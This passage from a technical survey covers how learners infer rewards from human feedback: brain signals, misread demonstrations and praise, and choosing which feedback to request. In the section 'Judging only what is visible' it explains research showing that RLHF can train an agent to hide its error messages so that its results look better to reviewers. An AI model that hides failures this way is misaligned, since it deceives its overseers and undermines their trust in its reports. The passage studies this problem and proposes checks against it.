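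They added the learned reward to the game's own reward, with a weight that halved about every 55 games. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025) used a fixed weight instead. At each step, a simulated robot arm's reward was increased by 0.5 − p multiplied by this weight, where p is the decoded probability of an error. The arm succeeded 22% of the time without this term, 37% with a weight of 0.3, and 14% with a weight of 0.5. At the highest weight, it often moved too cautiously to finish the task.

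*Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025) used 1 − p on a similar task, and the highest weight tested, 0.7, worked best. Late in training, the arm succeeded 39% of the time with EEG feedback, 54% with a detailed hand-written reward, and never with a reward based only on success and collisions. The best weight therefore has to be found for each task and reward formula.

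*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) notes that many earlier systems needed calibration for each user or retraining during use. Kim avoided both by training each decoder on eleven people and using it on a twelfth, with an accuracy of 70–90% for most people. But in both of these 2025 experiments, the EEG came from a public dataset of people who had watched a different robot, so any link between their reactions and the simulated arm's mistakes had to be simulated. The results show how a noisy decoder affects learning, but they don't show whether someone watching this arm could teach it.

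Kim suggests increasing the weight during training, whereas Xu and colleagues decreased it. Decreasing it seems the better default when the task has its own reliable reward, because real errors become rarer as the policy improves but false alarms don't.

### Blood flow and exertion

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines infrared light through the forehead to measure changes in blood flow. It tolerates movement better than EEG, but the signal lags brain activity by 5 to 7 seconds. A robot that acts once a second would have taken several more actions by then, so fNIRS suits judgments of a stretch of behaviour better than judgments of a single action.

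Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, recorded brain signals from 25 people as they watched or controlled a robot arm and two video games. Their classifiers distinguished good from bad behaviour with an average F1 score of 0.67, compared with 0.50 for guessing. F1 combines the share of bad behaviour detected with the share of detections that were correct. For people who were not in the training data, scores were between 0.44 and 0.54. Calibrating on a fifth of a new person's data raised them to between 0.52 and 0.57. The researchers report a 17% improvement from calibration, but the resulting scores are still close to guessing.

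Santaniello, Brower and colleagues then used recordings from 21 people to train a simulated robot arm in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026). Using the brain signal to adjust the learner's estimates of action values sped up training the most, using it to choose which experiences to replay helped a little, and adding it to the reward made almost no difference. The gains shrank when the researchers added noise to the decoder, so the brain data contributed to them. However, the training labels measured how closely the robot's actions matched those of near-optimal policies, not what the participants thought of them. The method can speed up learning of a known task, but it hasn't recovered anyone's preferences.

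Measures such as heart rate and skin conductance are even harder to interpret as judgments, because effort, fear and enjoyment can all raise them. They are more useful when the goal is itself a bodily state. *PulseRide* (2025) describes a robotic wheelchair that learns, in under 20 minutes, to keep each user's exertion within a personal moderate range. The wheelchair doesn't need to infer what the user thinks of the ride, but a reward for exertion alone would ignore whether they are comfortable or going where they want.

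### Surprise and disapproval

Reward learning requires evidence of what people disapprove of, but an error-related potential occurs when something violates their expectations. If a robot has crossed a rug every day for a month, its owner may still dislike the route but no longer be surprised by it. When the robot first goes around the rug, the owner may be surprised and pleased. A learner that penalises every action followed by an error-related potential could then penalise the better route.

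Surprise at rare events can't explain all of the signal. In Iturrate and colleagues' experiments, decoding accuracy stayed about the same as the devices went from random moves to mostly correct ones. Salazar-Gomez and colleagues found error-related potentials in sessions where half of the robot's choices were wrong. *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* also cites a study that looked for the signal when people judged a robot arm purely by subjective criteria.

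None of this separates pleasant surprises from unpleasant ones. To test whether a decoder can tell them apart, a builder can show people actions that are expected or unexpected, and wanted or unwanted, in all four combinations. If the decoder often labels unexpected but wanted actions as errors, the system should use its output only to decide when to ask the person a question.

A decoder trained on people's own ratings comes closer to detecting disapproval. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, had ten people rate generated images as satisfactory or not while wearing an EEG cap. The best decoder predicted the ratings with 80.7% accuracy, on data with equal numbers of satisfactory and unsatisfactory ratings and after the researchers had dropped images that people rated inconsistently. When the decoder detected dissatisfaction,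 a language model rewrote the prompt and the system generated a new image.

With GPT-4o's image generator, the share of satisfactory images rose from 65% to 92%. Retrying alone could explain this. If every attempt had a 65% chance of success and the user said when to stop, the share would reach 88% after one retry and 96% after two. The experiment didn't compare EEG with a button that requests another attempt. The decoder also learned from EEG recorded in about the two seconds before people pressed a button to give their rating. The system is meant for people who can't press a button, so it would need another way to detect when they have decided.

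### When a button is better

Xu and colleagues compared EEG with key presses. They asked online workers to press one key after each correct move in a maze and another after each wrong one. The table leaves out workers who labelled fewer than half of the moves.

| Feedback | Time between moves | Correct moves identified | Wrong moves identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys | 1.5 seconds | 74.1% | 53.4% |
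| Keys | 1.0 second | 69.8% | 52.6% |
| Keys | 0.5 seconds | 56.4% | 21.6% |
| EEG, with 12 other people | 1.5 seconds | 70% | 73% |

EEG caught more of the wrong moves than the workers' key presses did, but the conditions favoured EEG. The workers had to press a key after every move, whereas someone using a normal error button presses it only when something goes wrong. The workers were also anonymous and unsupervised, unlike the people in the laboratory.

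The experiment also doesn't show that EEG is better for very fast tasks. It didn't test EEG at half a second per move, where an 800-millisecond recording would overlap with the reaction to the next move. At the slowest speed, workers pressed the key for a wrong move after 539 milliseconds on average, before such a recording would have ended. The advantage of EEG is that people don't have to decide and act each time, which matters most when they must judge many actions in a row or are using their hands for something else.

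For most other tasks, a button is more reliable and costs almost nothing. If people use it correctly 95% of the time and 10% of actions are errors, 68% of the reported errors are real, compared with 31% for the decoder. EEG also requires a cap and usually a calibration session, and Iturrate and colleagues asked people to blink and move their eyes only during rest periods. The consent rules for facial reactions apply here too.

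The case for brain signals is strongest for people who can't use their hands or speak. *On Error-Related Potentials During Sensorimotor-Based Brain-Computer Interface* explains that other ways of correcting a brain-controlled device often depend on abilities its users have lost, or on the same imperfect decoding that caused the mistake. Researchers have detected error-related potentials in people with severe motor disabilities, but Iturrate's and Zhang's teams tested their systems only on able-bodied volunteers. A builder should test the decoder with the intended users, in sessions as long as those in daily life, and compare it with any deliberate signal they can still give, such as a long blink.

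## When the meaning of feedback is misread

A decoder misreads a brain signal if it treats surprise as disapproval. A learner can also misinterpret feedback that it records perfectly, such as a demonstration or a word of praise. This happens when people give feedback differently from how the learner's model assumes they do, a problem called misspecification.

More data doesn't correct such a mistake. Suppose a person thinks crossing the rug is mildly bad and demonstrates ten trips across the room. A sofa hides the way around, so they think the robot can only cross or halt. With β = 1, they will cross about seven times and halt about three. A learner with the right choice set then gives "mildly bad" a probability of 0.97. A learner that wrongly assumes they also considered going around gives "harmless" a probability of 0.99, because it counts every crossing as a rejection of the detour. Its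 robot will cross the rug on every trip and get a return of 1, although 2 is available.

### Options the person didn't have or notice

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies this kind of error. In its example, a shop sells a large, plain, cheap pack of peanuts and a small, flashy, expensive one. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

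Freedman and colleagues sort these errors by how the assumed choice set overlaps with the real one, and by whether the person had access to the best option in either set. They simulated each class of error 24 times in grids containing lava and a goal. They measured regret against a learner that uses the real choice set, so negative regret means the error helped.

| Options the learner assumes | Who has the best option | Mean regret |
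|---|---|---|
| Only some of the person's | Both | 0.04 |
| All of the person's and some others | Both | −0.04 |
| Some of the person's and some others | Both | −0.001 |
| All of the person's and some others | Only the learner's set | 0.23 |
| Some of the person's and some others | Only the learner's set | 2.06 |

Many errors made no difference to what the robot did, since the median regret was zero in every class. But one case in the last row had a regret of 24.7.

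The first two rows cancel out because swapping the two choice sets turns one kind of error into the other. Suppose a person would choose the same option from set X as from set Y. After seeing that choice, the robot earns 5 points if it assumes X and 3 if it assumes Y. Wrongly assuming Y therefore loses 2 points, and wrongly assuming X gains 2. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero if the person's choice is the same either way and each error is as likely as its reverse. The robot's builders can't rely on this, because their errors usually go in one direction. For example, someone who knows every route through a building will keep assuming that visitors know them too.

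The fourth kind of error can arise because most people think of a "goal" as the place where a path ends. Freedman and colleagues simulated someone who considered only paths that end at the goal, in a grid where every such path crossed lava. This person demonstrated a long path through the lava. The robot's choice set also included a path that avoided the lava and never reached the goal, so the robot treated the demonstration as a rejection of that path. The regret was 0.666.

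In the last row, the learner can infer the opposite of what the person wants when the person's choice is the worst option in the assumed set. In one simulation, the person chose between two bad paths and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's set contained that path and several shorter ones with less lava, but not the path the person had rejected. The robot concluded that the person wanted long paths and lava. This can't happen if the assumed set includes everything the person could have chosen, because the set then contains at least one option worse than the choice.

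Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming a large choice set when in doubt. They base this advice on randomly generated sets, which they acknowledge are unrealistic. In the peanut and goal examples, the assumed set was too large. A better rule is to include the bad options that a person could have chosen and remove the good ones that they probably didn't notice. An interface can help by listing the options before the person gives a demonstration. If someone chooses an option outside the assumed set, that choice is direct evidence that the set is wrong, and the learner should fall back on a cautious policy.

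### Praise for improvement

People often praise a learner for doing better than usual. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho et al., 2017) describes an experiment in which online workers each trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without stepping on green ones. For the first two rounds, some dogs walked straight through the green squares, others took a safe but slow route, and others took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the safe but slow route. Trainers rated each step from −50 to 50, and the table shows their average rating for the first step of that round.

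| The dog's earlier behaviour | Rating of the same step |
|---|---|
| Walked through the green squares | +9.8 |
| Took the slow route | −18.3 |
| Took the best route | −10.8 |

A learner that treats these ratings as fixed scores will find the same step good in one session and bad in another. MacGlashan and colleagues instead model feedback as the advantage of an action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

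An action's advantage is Q − V, where Q is the value of the action and V is the average value of what the learner currently does in that state. Suppose crossing the rug is mildly bad, halting is worse, and going around is better. Crossing then has an advantage of +1 for a robot that usually halts and −1 for one that usually goes around. Once the robot always goes around, going around has an advantage of zero, so the praise for it fades.

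A reward model can use this idea if the probability of praise is F(A), where F is the same curve as in the ordered-logit model. The table shows the posterior probabilities that crossing the rug is harmless, mildly bad or very bad, after a person reacts to the robot crossing it.

| What the robot usually does | After praise | After criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Halts | 0.53, 0.41, 0.07 | 0.04, 0.22, 0.74 |
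| Goes around | 0.72, 0.26, 0.02 | 0.14, 0.37, 0.50 |

If a person criticizes a robot for crossing when it usually halts, that is strong evidence that crossing is very bad, because the person thinks even doing nothing would have been better. The builder therefore has to record which version of the policy people were watching, and preferably what they had seen it do before.

COACH, MacGlashan and colleagues' own algorithm, needs no reward model. After each piece of feedback f, it changes the policy's parameters θ by

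Δθ = α·f·∇log π(a | s)

where α is the step size. Praise makes the action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. If the feedback equals the advantage, the policy converges to one that no small change would improve. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends the method to deep neural networks.

One of the researchers used COACH to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER, which learns to predict the trainer's response, learned only the three simpler ones. TAMER also unlearned a behaviour after the trainer praised it. The trainer first taught the robot to stay still near a ball by giving many rewards in quick succession, then taught it to drive towards a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer gave it a single reward. TAMER treated this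 as a lower score for staying still, and the robot drove off. The comparison involved one expert trainer, so it doesn't show how much COACH would help ordinary users.

The same problem can affect ratings collected over months. Users who have got used to a better chatbot may give three stars to an answer that once earned five. This is another reason to have people rate the same reference items in each period.

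### Praise as a message

Praise can also mean "that was the right step" without implying that the learner should collect as much praise as possible. People do give feedback that rewards loops like the one in the earlier hypothetical example, where a robot steps back and forth to gain points.

In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house and stay out of the garden. People rated single steps on a scale from −1, a mild shock, to +1, a few treats. The researchers added up the ratings for a six-step loop along the path and back through the garden. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 and averaged +1.20. A dog maximising its total reward would therefore keep walking in circles and never enter the house. Seventeen people tended to reward any step that stayed on the path, even one leading away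 from the house, which makes loops even more rewarding.

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) ran three experiments with 180 people each to test whether people stop rewarding a loop once they see a learner exploit it. Some people trained programs that maximised the sum of their feedback, and others trained programs that treated each response as a clue to the behaviour the trainer wanted. Both kinds of program learned to stay on the path, but only the second kind reliably learned to enter the house, while the first kind stayed outside to collect praise. People training dogs didn't reduce their praise for intermediate steps when a dog exploited it.

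The programs that maximised feedback could learn the task from a simulated trainer that gave a large reward only at the house and punished wrong steps. Human trainers didn't teach that way. Once a dog had done the task perfectly for seven days, the average total feedback for the loop was no longer clearly above zero, but by then the dog didn't need the feedback.

The programs that succeeded used Bayes' rule over possible target policies:

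P(π\* | feedback) ∝ P(π\*) · Π P(fᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ, π\*)

Here π\* is the behaviour the trainer wants, and fᵢ is the response to action aᵢ in state sᵢ. Praising the same correct step twenty times makes the learner more certain that the step is correct, but doesn't make it worth repeating twenty times.

The likelihood still has to match how the trainer gives feedback. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) treat feedback as communication that depends on the trainer's strategy, because some trainers communicate something even by staying silent. For the seventeen people who rewarded any step on the path, praise meant only that the step was allowed, not that it was correct. A builder can include both uses of praise in the likelihood and infer which one each person follows.

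### Teaching and ordinary behaviour

Demonstrations raise a similar question, because people who are teaching behave differently from people who are just doing a task. In *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016), people walked across a grid with coloured tiles, some of which took away points. One group did the task, while the other knew that a partner would watch them to learn which colours were safe. The teaching group visited more kinds of safe tile and sometimes looped over the same ones, revisiting tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the first group.

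A learner can go wrong by missing that a person is teaching, or by assuming that a person is teaching when they aren't. Milli and Dragan (2019) compare the two errors in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*. Suppose a robot must learn whether it may walk on some grass, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely. If the grass is allowed, a person who is just walking takes the grass or the pavement equally often, while a teacher takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If the grass is forbidden, both take the pavement.

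| The robot assumes the person is | Probability that grass is allowed, after they take the pavement |
|---|---|
| Just walking | 0.33 |
| Teaching | 0 |

If the person is teaching but the robot treats them as just walking, its conclusion is right but too weak. If the robot instead treats an ordinary walk as teaching, then when grass is allowed it will be certain of the wrong answer half the time.

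Milli and Dragan prove that this ordering holds for any task in which the person and the robot share a payoff. A literal robot assumes that people are simply doing the task. It does at least as well with a teacher as with someone who isn't teaching, because a teacher adapts the demonstration to help it. With someone who isn't teaching, it does at least as well as a robot that expects teaching, because its assumption is correct. So a robot that wrongly assumes people are simply doing the task does at least as well as one that wrongly expects teaching. The proof assumes that people who try to teach don't make things worse.

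They also tested both kinds of robot on data from the coloured-tile experiment. The literal robot inferred the reward function more accurately than the robot that expected teaching when people were just doing the task. It was also slightly more accurate when people were trying to teach, though that difference was not significant. One reason is that only 70% of the people asked to teach fitted the model of teaching better than the model of ordinary behaviour. In simulations with a similar mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90%, which explains only part of its poor result. Ho and colleagues also found that a standard algorithm, which assumes no teaching, learned more from people who were teaching than from people just doing the task. A sensible default is therefore to ask people to teach but interpret their demonstrations literally.

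The model of teaching predicted the teachers' behaviour better than the literal model, but using it to infer rewards gave no better results. Milli and Dragan show how this can happen with an example of nine observations of three behaviours. The first behaviour occurs only under reward function A, and the third only under B. The second occurs once under A and twice under B, so a model only needs the right odds for this behaviour to infer the reward function. One model gets those odds right but badly underestimates how often the third behaviour occurs. Another predicts the third behaviour well but treats the second as equally likely under A and B. This other model predicts the nine behaviours better, but it gives a lower probability to the correct reward functions (0.125 against 0.148). A builder should therefore compare models of people on how well they recover a known reward function, as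 well as on how well they predict feedback.

People who label data may also be trying to teach the system. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites studies from 2024 and 2025 in which people changed their answers when they believed a system would learn from them. Some overrode their own judgment to teach the system a norm. The instructions should specify whether the developer wants to know what labellers would like for themselves or what they think the system should do for everyone.

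### Judging only what is visible

People can only judge what they see. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse people who compare trajectories from incomplete records. The person considers what might have happened, and prefers the record with the higher expected return:

P(o preferred to o′) = F(β·(E[G | o] − E[G | o′]))

Here o and o′ are the two records, G is the true return, and the averages use the person's own beliefs. Ordinary RLHF treats these expected returns as the true returns, so it trains the policy to produce records that look good to the person.

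Suppose an agent installs software, can hide error messages, and succeeds half the time. A success is worth 4, a reported failure −2, a hidden failure −3, and not trying 0. Reporting errors is the better policy, with an average return of 1 compared with 0.5 for hiding them. But a person who sees no message may think the agent probably didn't try. If they put the chance of a hidden failure at 20%, they will value the empty log at −0.6, and hiding errors will appear to have an average return of 1.7. RLHF will then teach the agent to hide its errors, unless the person puts the chance of a hidden failure above two-thirds.

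Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation: the policy makes people overestimate its results, whether or not it intends to deceive them. People who are too suspicious cause the opposite problem, overjustification, in which the policy gives up reward to prove that it did the work. Suppose a quiet success is worth 4, a success with a long, unwanted log is worth 3, and a skipped job is worth 0. If the person sees no log and thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent skipped the job, a quiet success looks worth only 2, so the agent learns to write the log. Lang and colleagues assume that each history always produces the same record. They prove that a policy that looks best but isn't must then show at least one of these faults when compared with a truly best policy that doesn't also look best.

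One remedy is to include the person's beliefs in the likelihood. In four simulated tests where ordinary RLHF chose a suboptimal policy, this method found the best policy in three, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three to luck. The method requires knowing what people believe when they see each record, and it can learn only the average value of outcomes that look identical. In the installation example, a success looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed its error messages, so the feedback can't rule out a reward function that favours suppressing them.

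Showing people more of each run is usually easier. A developer can have a few reviewers read the full logs for a random sample of runs and rate them, then compare those ratings with ordinary users' ratings. If the gap grows during training, the policy is getting better at appearing to do well.

### Bringing people closer to the model

Builders can also change how people give feedback, so that it fits the assumptions built into the learner. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this with short clips of a vehicle that loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. In one clip the vehicle collects a coin while driving away from the destination, and in another it drives straight towards the destination. The first clip has the higher total, but the second shows better decisions. Most learners are built on the assumption that people compare totals. If people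 compare decisions instead, the learner will wrongly infer that the moves in the second clip earn reward.

The researchers taught everyone the scoring rules, so the true reward function was known. They then tried to make people judge by totals or by decisions.

| Change | Did people follow the chosen rule more closely? |
|---|---|
| Showing each clip's total, or the points its decisions lost | Yes, for both rules |
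| Training people to work out either number | Yes, for both rules |
| The same training, followed by a different game | Yes for totals, no for decisions |
| Rewording the question | Only for some rules and settings |

The first change needs the true reward function, so it is useful only in experiments. Training people is practical, but learning to judge by decisions and then learning a new game seems to have tired them. Those taught to judge by decisions reported more trouble concentrating than those taught to judge by totals.

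People's closer agreement with the model didn't always produce better reward functions. Reward functions learned from people trained to judge by decisions produced near-optimal behaviour more often, but training people to judge by totals gave comparatively poor results, even though they followed the rule. A builder who trains labellers should therefore test the resulting policy as well as check that the labellers follow the rule.

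Another risk is changing what people say they want. In these experiments the researchers supplied the reward function, so they could tell whether people had changed how they judged or what they valued, which they couldn't do with real preferences. An instruction such as "judge the decisions, not the outcome" is fairly safe, but "prefer concise answers" replaces the labellers' preferences with the developer's.

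### Testing for a misreading

Most of these errors have a simple test, often borrowed from the experiment that found them.

| Possible error | Test | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| The person missed an option | Point it out and ask again | The choice changes |
| Praise depends on past performance | Show the same behaviour after good runs and after bad ones | The ratings differ |
| Praise is a message | Add up the feedback around loops that return to the start | The total is positive |
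| Demonstrators are teaching | Ask half of them to do the task only for themselves | The two groups behave differently |
| The person can't see enough | Show half the raters the full record | The ratings differ |

A pilot with a known reward function tests all the assumptions together. The builder explains the scoring rules, collects feedback with the real interface, and pays people according to how well the system later scores. If the learned reward function leads to high regret in the pilot, it is unlikely to do better where nobody can check. A good result is weaker evidence, because people may apply newly learned rules more carefully than their own preferences.

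Asking people what they meant takes less effort. After a small share of stops, ratings and demonstrations, the interface can ask what the person expected to happen and which other options they considered. In the sofa example, the answer "I didn't know it could go around" would reveal the error after one trip. People can't always explain their own choices, so these answers are more useful for finding missing options than for measuring how much each feature matters.

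The builder can also hold back some feedback of a different type and check whether the reward model predicts it. After the ten demonstrations with the hidden route, the learner with the wrong choice set predicts that the person will prefer "cross" to "around" in about 15 of 20 comparisons. The person will do so in only about 5, because a comparison shows them both routes. Held-out demonstrations would reveal much less, since the person would overlook the same route again.

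The second type of feedback must not share the suspected fault. If people can't see the rug, their ratings and comparisons will agree and both will be wrong. If the two types disagree, that doesn't show which one the learner has misread, and a wrong value of β or a faulty sensor can also cause the disagreement. The builder should look at the cases where the two types conflict and ask the people who gave the feedback about those first.

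## Choosing which feedback to ask for

A builder who knows how people give each kind of feedback can work out which kind is worth their time. The usual measure is expected information gain, which is how much an answer will reduce the learner's uncertainty about the reward function on average, in bits:

I = Σ P(R) · Σ P(c | R) · log₂(P(c | R) / P(c))

The outer sum runs over the candidate reward functions R, and the inner sum runs over the possible answers c. P(c) is the probability of answer c, averaged over the candidates. An answer is informative only if some candidates make it more likely than others. The learner can calculate the gain before asking anything, because the formula uses only the likelihoods.

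In the rug example, three equally likely reward functions give 1.58 bits of uncertainty. Suppose β is 1 and a person watches the robot set off across the rug, ready to press stop. The average probability that they press it is 0.40. Pressing stop would remove 0.59 bits of uncertainty and not pressing it would remove 0.31, so the expected gain is 0.40 × 0.59 + 0.60 × 0.31, or 0.42 bits. The expected gain is 0.32 bits for a comparison between crossing and going around, and 0.31 bits for a demonstration.

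These figures ignore how long each answer takes. The times in the next table are assumptions.

| Feedback | Bits | Seconds | Bits per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching a live trip, ready to stop it | 0.42 | 20 | 1.3 |
| Comparing recordings of two trips | 0.32 | 45 | 0.4 |
| Comparing two routes on a map | 0.32 | 5 | 3.8 |
| Demonstrating with a joystick | 0.31 | 30 | 0.6 |
| Demonstrating by drawing a route on a map | 0.31 | 8 | 2.3 |

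Comparisons can be the best or the worst type of feedback to ask for, depending on the interface. If someone already has to supervise a robot, they can give feedback by stopping it, which takes no extra time.

Another problem is that information gain weights all uncertainty equally. When the way around the rug is open, the robot will go around whether or not the person presses stop, so watching for one stop doesn't improve its route. A comparison or a demonstration might show that the person prefers to cross the rug, and each raises the robot's expected return by 0.13 points. If a box blocks the way around, watching for a stop raises expected return by 0.45 points, a comparison by 0.14 and a demonstration by 0.11. A builder who knows what decisions the system will face should therefore choose questions by how much they are expected to reduce regret. Bıyık describes extending his method for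 choosing comparisons to goals other than reducing uncertainty about the reward function.

### Why no type is always best

Larian and colleagues measured how much of the space of possible reward weights remains after feedback from someone who never makes mistakes. With five randomly chosen pieces of feedback, demonstrations left the smallest region, followed by comparisons, corrections and stops. Demonstrations did best with any number of pieces from 1 to 20, though comparisons were nearly as good by 15. But Larian and colleagues prove that with unlimited feedback, comparisons leave a smaller region than any of the other three.

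This is because each type of feedback cuts the space of reward functions differently. A comparison, correction or stop cuts it with one plane, and a demonstration cuts it with many. The direction of each cut depends on how the features of the preferred trajectory differ from those of the other. Demonstrations never rank two inferior trajectories against each other, so later ones tend to repeat earlier cuts. Corrections relate only trajectories with the same start. A stop compares a trajectory with a shortened version of itself, so it provides evidence only about features along that path. Comparisons can pair any two trajectories, so enough of them can make all of these cuts and more.

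The content of a question can matter more than its type. In a grid with lava, rewards learned from stops of the robot led to lower regret on new layouts than rewards learned from randomly chosen comparisons. Most stops came when the robot was about to enter lava, whereas two random trajectories rarely differed in how much lava they touched.

Even unlimited feedback of every type may not identify the reward function if it all comes from one environment. In the rug example, the "mildly bad" reward function gives 3 points for reaching the far side, −1 for the detour and −2 for touching the rug. A different function that gives 2, 0 and −1 produces the same returns: 1 for crossing, 2 for going around and 0 for halting. No feedback in this room can distinguish the two functions. In a room where the detour is three times as long, going around is worth 0 under the first function and 2 under the second,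 while crossing is worth 1 under both. If the first function is the true one, a robot that had learned the second would go around and earn 0 instead of 1.

Larian and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose a second environment contains a difference between trajectories that no combination of differences in the first can reproduce. Some wrong reward function will then fit all the feedback from the first environment but misrank two trajectories in the second.

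Their teaching method therefore chooses environments first, repeatedly adding the one that allows the most new cuts. It then chooses feedback within those environments in the same way. They generated 50 layouts for each of two tasks and held back ten for testing. The method achieved zero or near-zero regret on the held-back layouts, while the same amount of randomly chosen feedback left more regret. It needed about five environments for demonstrations and nine for stops. The method requires a teacher who already knows the true reward function, so a builder can't use it directly to discover someone's preferences. But the builder can look for environments that separate features that usually occur together, such as short routes and rugs.

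The best type of feedback also changes as the learner finds out more. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* describes a simulated learner that could ask for a demonstration or a comparison at each of ten steps. Demonstrations were best early on, when it knew little, and comparisons were best later, for settling the details. Comparisons became the better choice sooner than Larian and colleagues' results would suggest, probably because this learner chose each comparison to split the remaining candidate reward functions, whereas theirs chose comparisons at random. Repeating a question also becomes less informative in the rug example. After one demonstration of "around", a second provides 0.24 bits, down from 0.31 for the first, but watching for a stop still provides 0.39.

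### When people make mistakes

Both of those studies assumed that people never err. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) simulated people who do. The best demonstration carried more information than the best comparison when β was high and the same for every type of feedback, but less when β was low.

A demonstrator can choose from many trajectories, most of which may reveal little about the reward, and a careless person often picks one of those. A comparison can leave them out and offer only two trajectories on which the candidate reward functions differ greatly.

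In practice, β also differs between feedback types. If an awkward joystick lowers β to 0.2 for demonstrations in the rug example, a demonstration provides only 0.025 bits, about a thirteenth as much as a comparison with β = 1. A learner that assumes β = 1 for both will estimate that they are almost equally useful.

The learner uses β both to choose a question and to interpret the answer, and Ghosal and colleagues tested the two uses separately. In one simulation, β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stops, while the default learner assumed 1 for all three. Using the right values to choose questions mattered more here, because the default understated how reliable the comparisons were. In another simulation, the default of 10 was too high for every feedback type, and using the right values to interpret the answers mattered more.

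### Why it is safer to guess low

To study only how learners interpret feedback, Ghosal and colleagues used a 10-by-10 grid whose coloured squares had unknown rewards. Three learners each received five pieces of feedback. One assumed β = 1, one estimated β from earlier feedback, and one knew the true value. The learner that estimated β did about as well as the one that knew it. The learner that assumed β = 1 had much higher regret when people were less reliable than β = 1 implies, but hardly any extra regret when they were more reliable.

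Overestimating β is worse because the learner then treats mistakes as strong evidence, as in the earlier example of the person who let the robot slip onto the rug. If a mistake loses Δ points, its probability under the true reward function is at most e^(−β·Δ). The slip loses 4 points, so its probability is at most about two in a billion with β = 5 and about 0.45 with β = 0.2.

Underestimating β still makes the robot learn too little from a stop. With β = 0.2, a stop raises the probability of "very bad" only to 0.43, instead of 0.74. If a box then blocks the way around, crossing has an expected return of 0.23, so the robot crosses the rug despite having been told to stop, and only a second stop changes its decision. A robot should therefore always obey a stop at once, whatever it has concluded about the reward.

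Even when the person never errs, the true reward function doesn't always have the highest likelihood. Ghosal and colleagues also argue that it does, whatever β the learner assumes, but their proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, which also depends on the reward function. For example, someone who never errs and finds crossing mildly bad will prefer "around". With β = 1, that answer has a probability of 0.73 under "mildly bad" and 0.98 under "very bad", so the wrong reward function has the higher likelihood.

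### Calibrating β on a known reward

Ghosal and colleagues estimate β by giving people a known reward function, asking for feedback that follows it, and finding the β that makes this feedback most probable. In the Boltzmann model, this is the value at which the model's average reward equals people's average reward. Suppose a builder tells people that crossing the rug is mildly bad and asks them to demonstrate a trip. β is 1 if their demonstrations earn 1.58 points on average, and 0.2 if they earn 1.13.

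The simulated calibration used five pieces of feedback on each of four reward functions, and twenty answers can still leave a lot of uncertainty. If the true β is 1 and every question compares two trajectories whose rewards differ by one point, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.5, which falls to about 0.35 if the rewards differ by two points. When the estimate is uncertain, it makes sense to use a value near the low end of the plausible range. The builder should also calibrate every feedback type on the same reward functions so that the coefficients share a scale.

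Fitting β can partly make up for systematic errors. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted and also gave too much weight to intense moments. Fitting β reduced regret from 0.37 to 0.11, on a scale where 0 matches the true reward function and 1 is no better than acting at random. A learner that knew the exact biases had a regret of 0.05. Fitting β didn't help with simulated people who were too optimistic about what their actions would lead to. The best-fitting β for these people varied across reward functions, so a value calibrated on one task didn't carry over to the next.

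Seven people then did a user study in the same kind of grid. For each of five reward functions, they gave five demonstrations and five comparisons. To make demonstrating hard, the researchers ran the grid at six steps per second and had the marker keep sliding in its last direction if the person didn't press a key in time. For comparisons, people had unlimited time and could see how long each trajectory spent on each colour. The learner calibrated β on four of the reward functions and tried to infer the fifth.

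| Feedback | Did fitting β beat assuming β = 1? | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Yes | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | No clear difference | 0.34 |
| Learner chooses between them | Yes | 0.0001 |

Fitting made little difference for comparisons because people answered them almost perfectly. It helped most when the learner also chose what to ask for. The 35 trials came from seven people, so the evidence is probably weaker than the p-values indicate. The study also doesn't show how well people can apply their own preferences, or how large the benefit would be if demonstrating were easier.

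### What feedback costs people

In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) choose questions by the bits of information gained per second rather than per answer. They timed online workers judging whether words were positive or negative, then used simulated annotators, based on real word ratings, to find how many answers a classifier needed to reach 75% accuracy. Multiplying the time per answer by the number of answers gives the total time.

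| Question | Seconds per answer | Answers needed | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 |
| Pick the most positive or negative of four words and label it | 6.5 | 468 | 51 |
| Rank four words and mark where the positive ones end | 17.3 | 191 | 55 |

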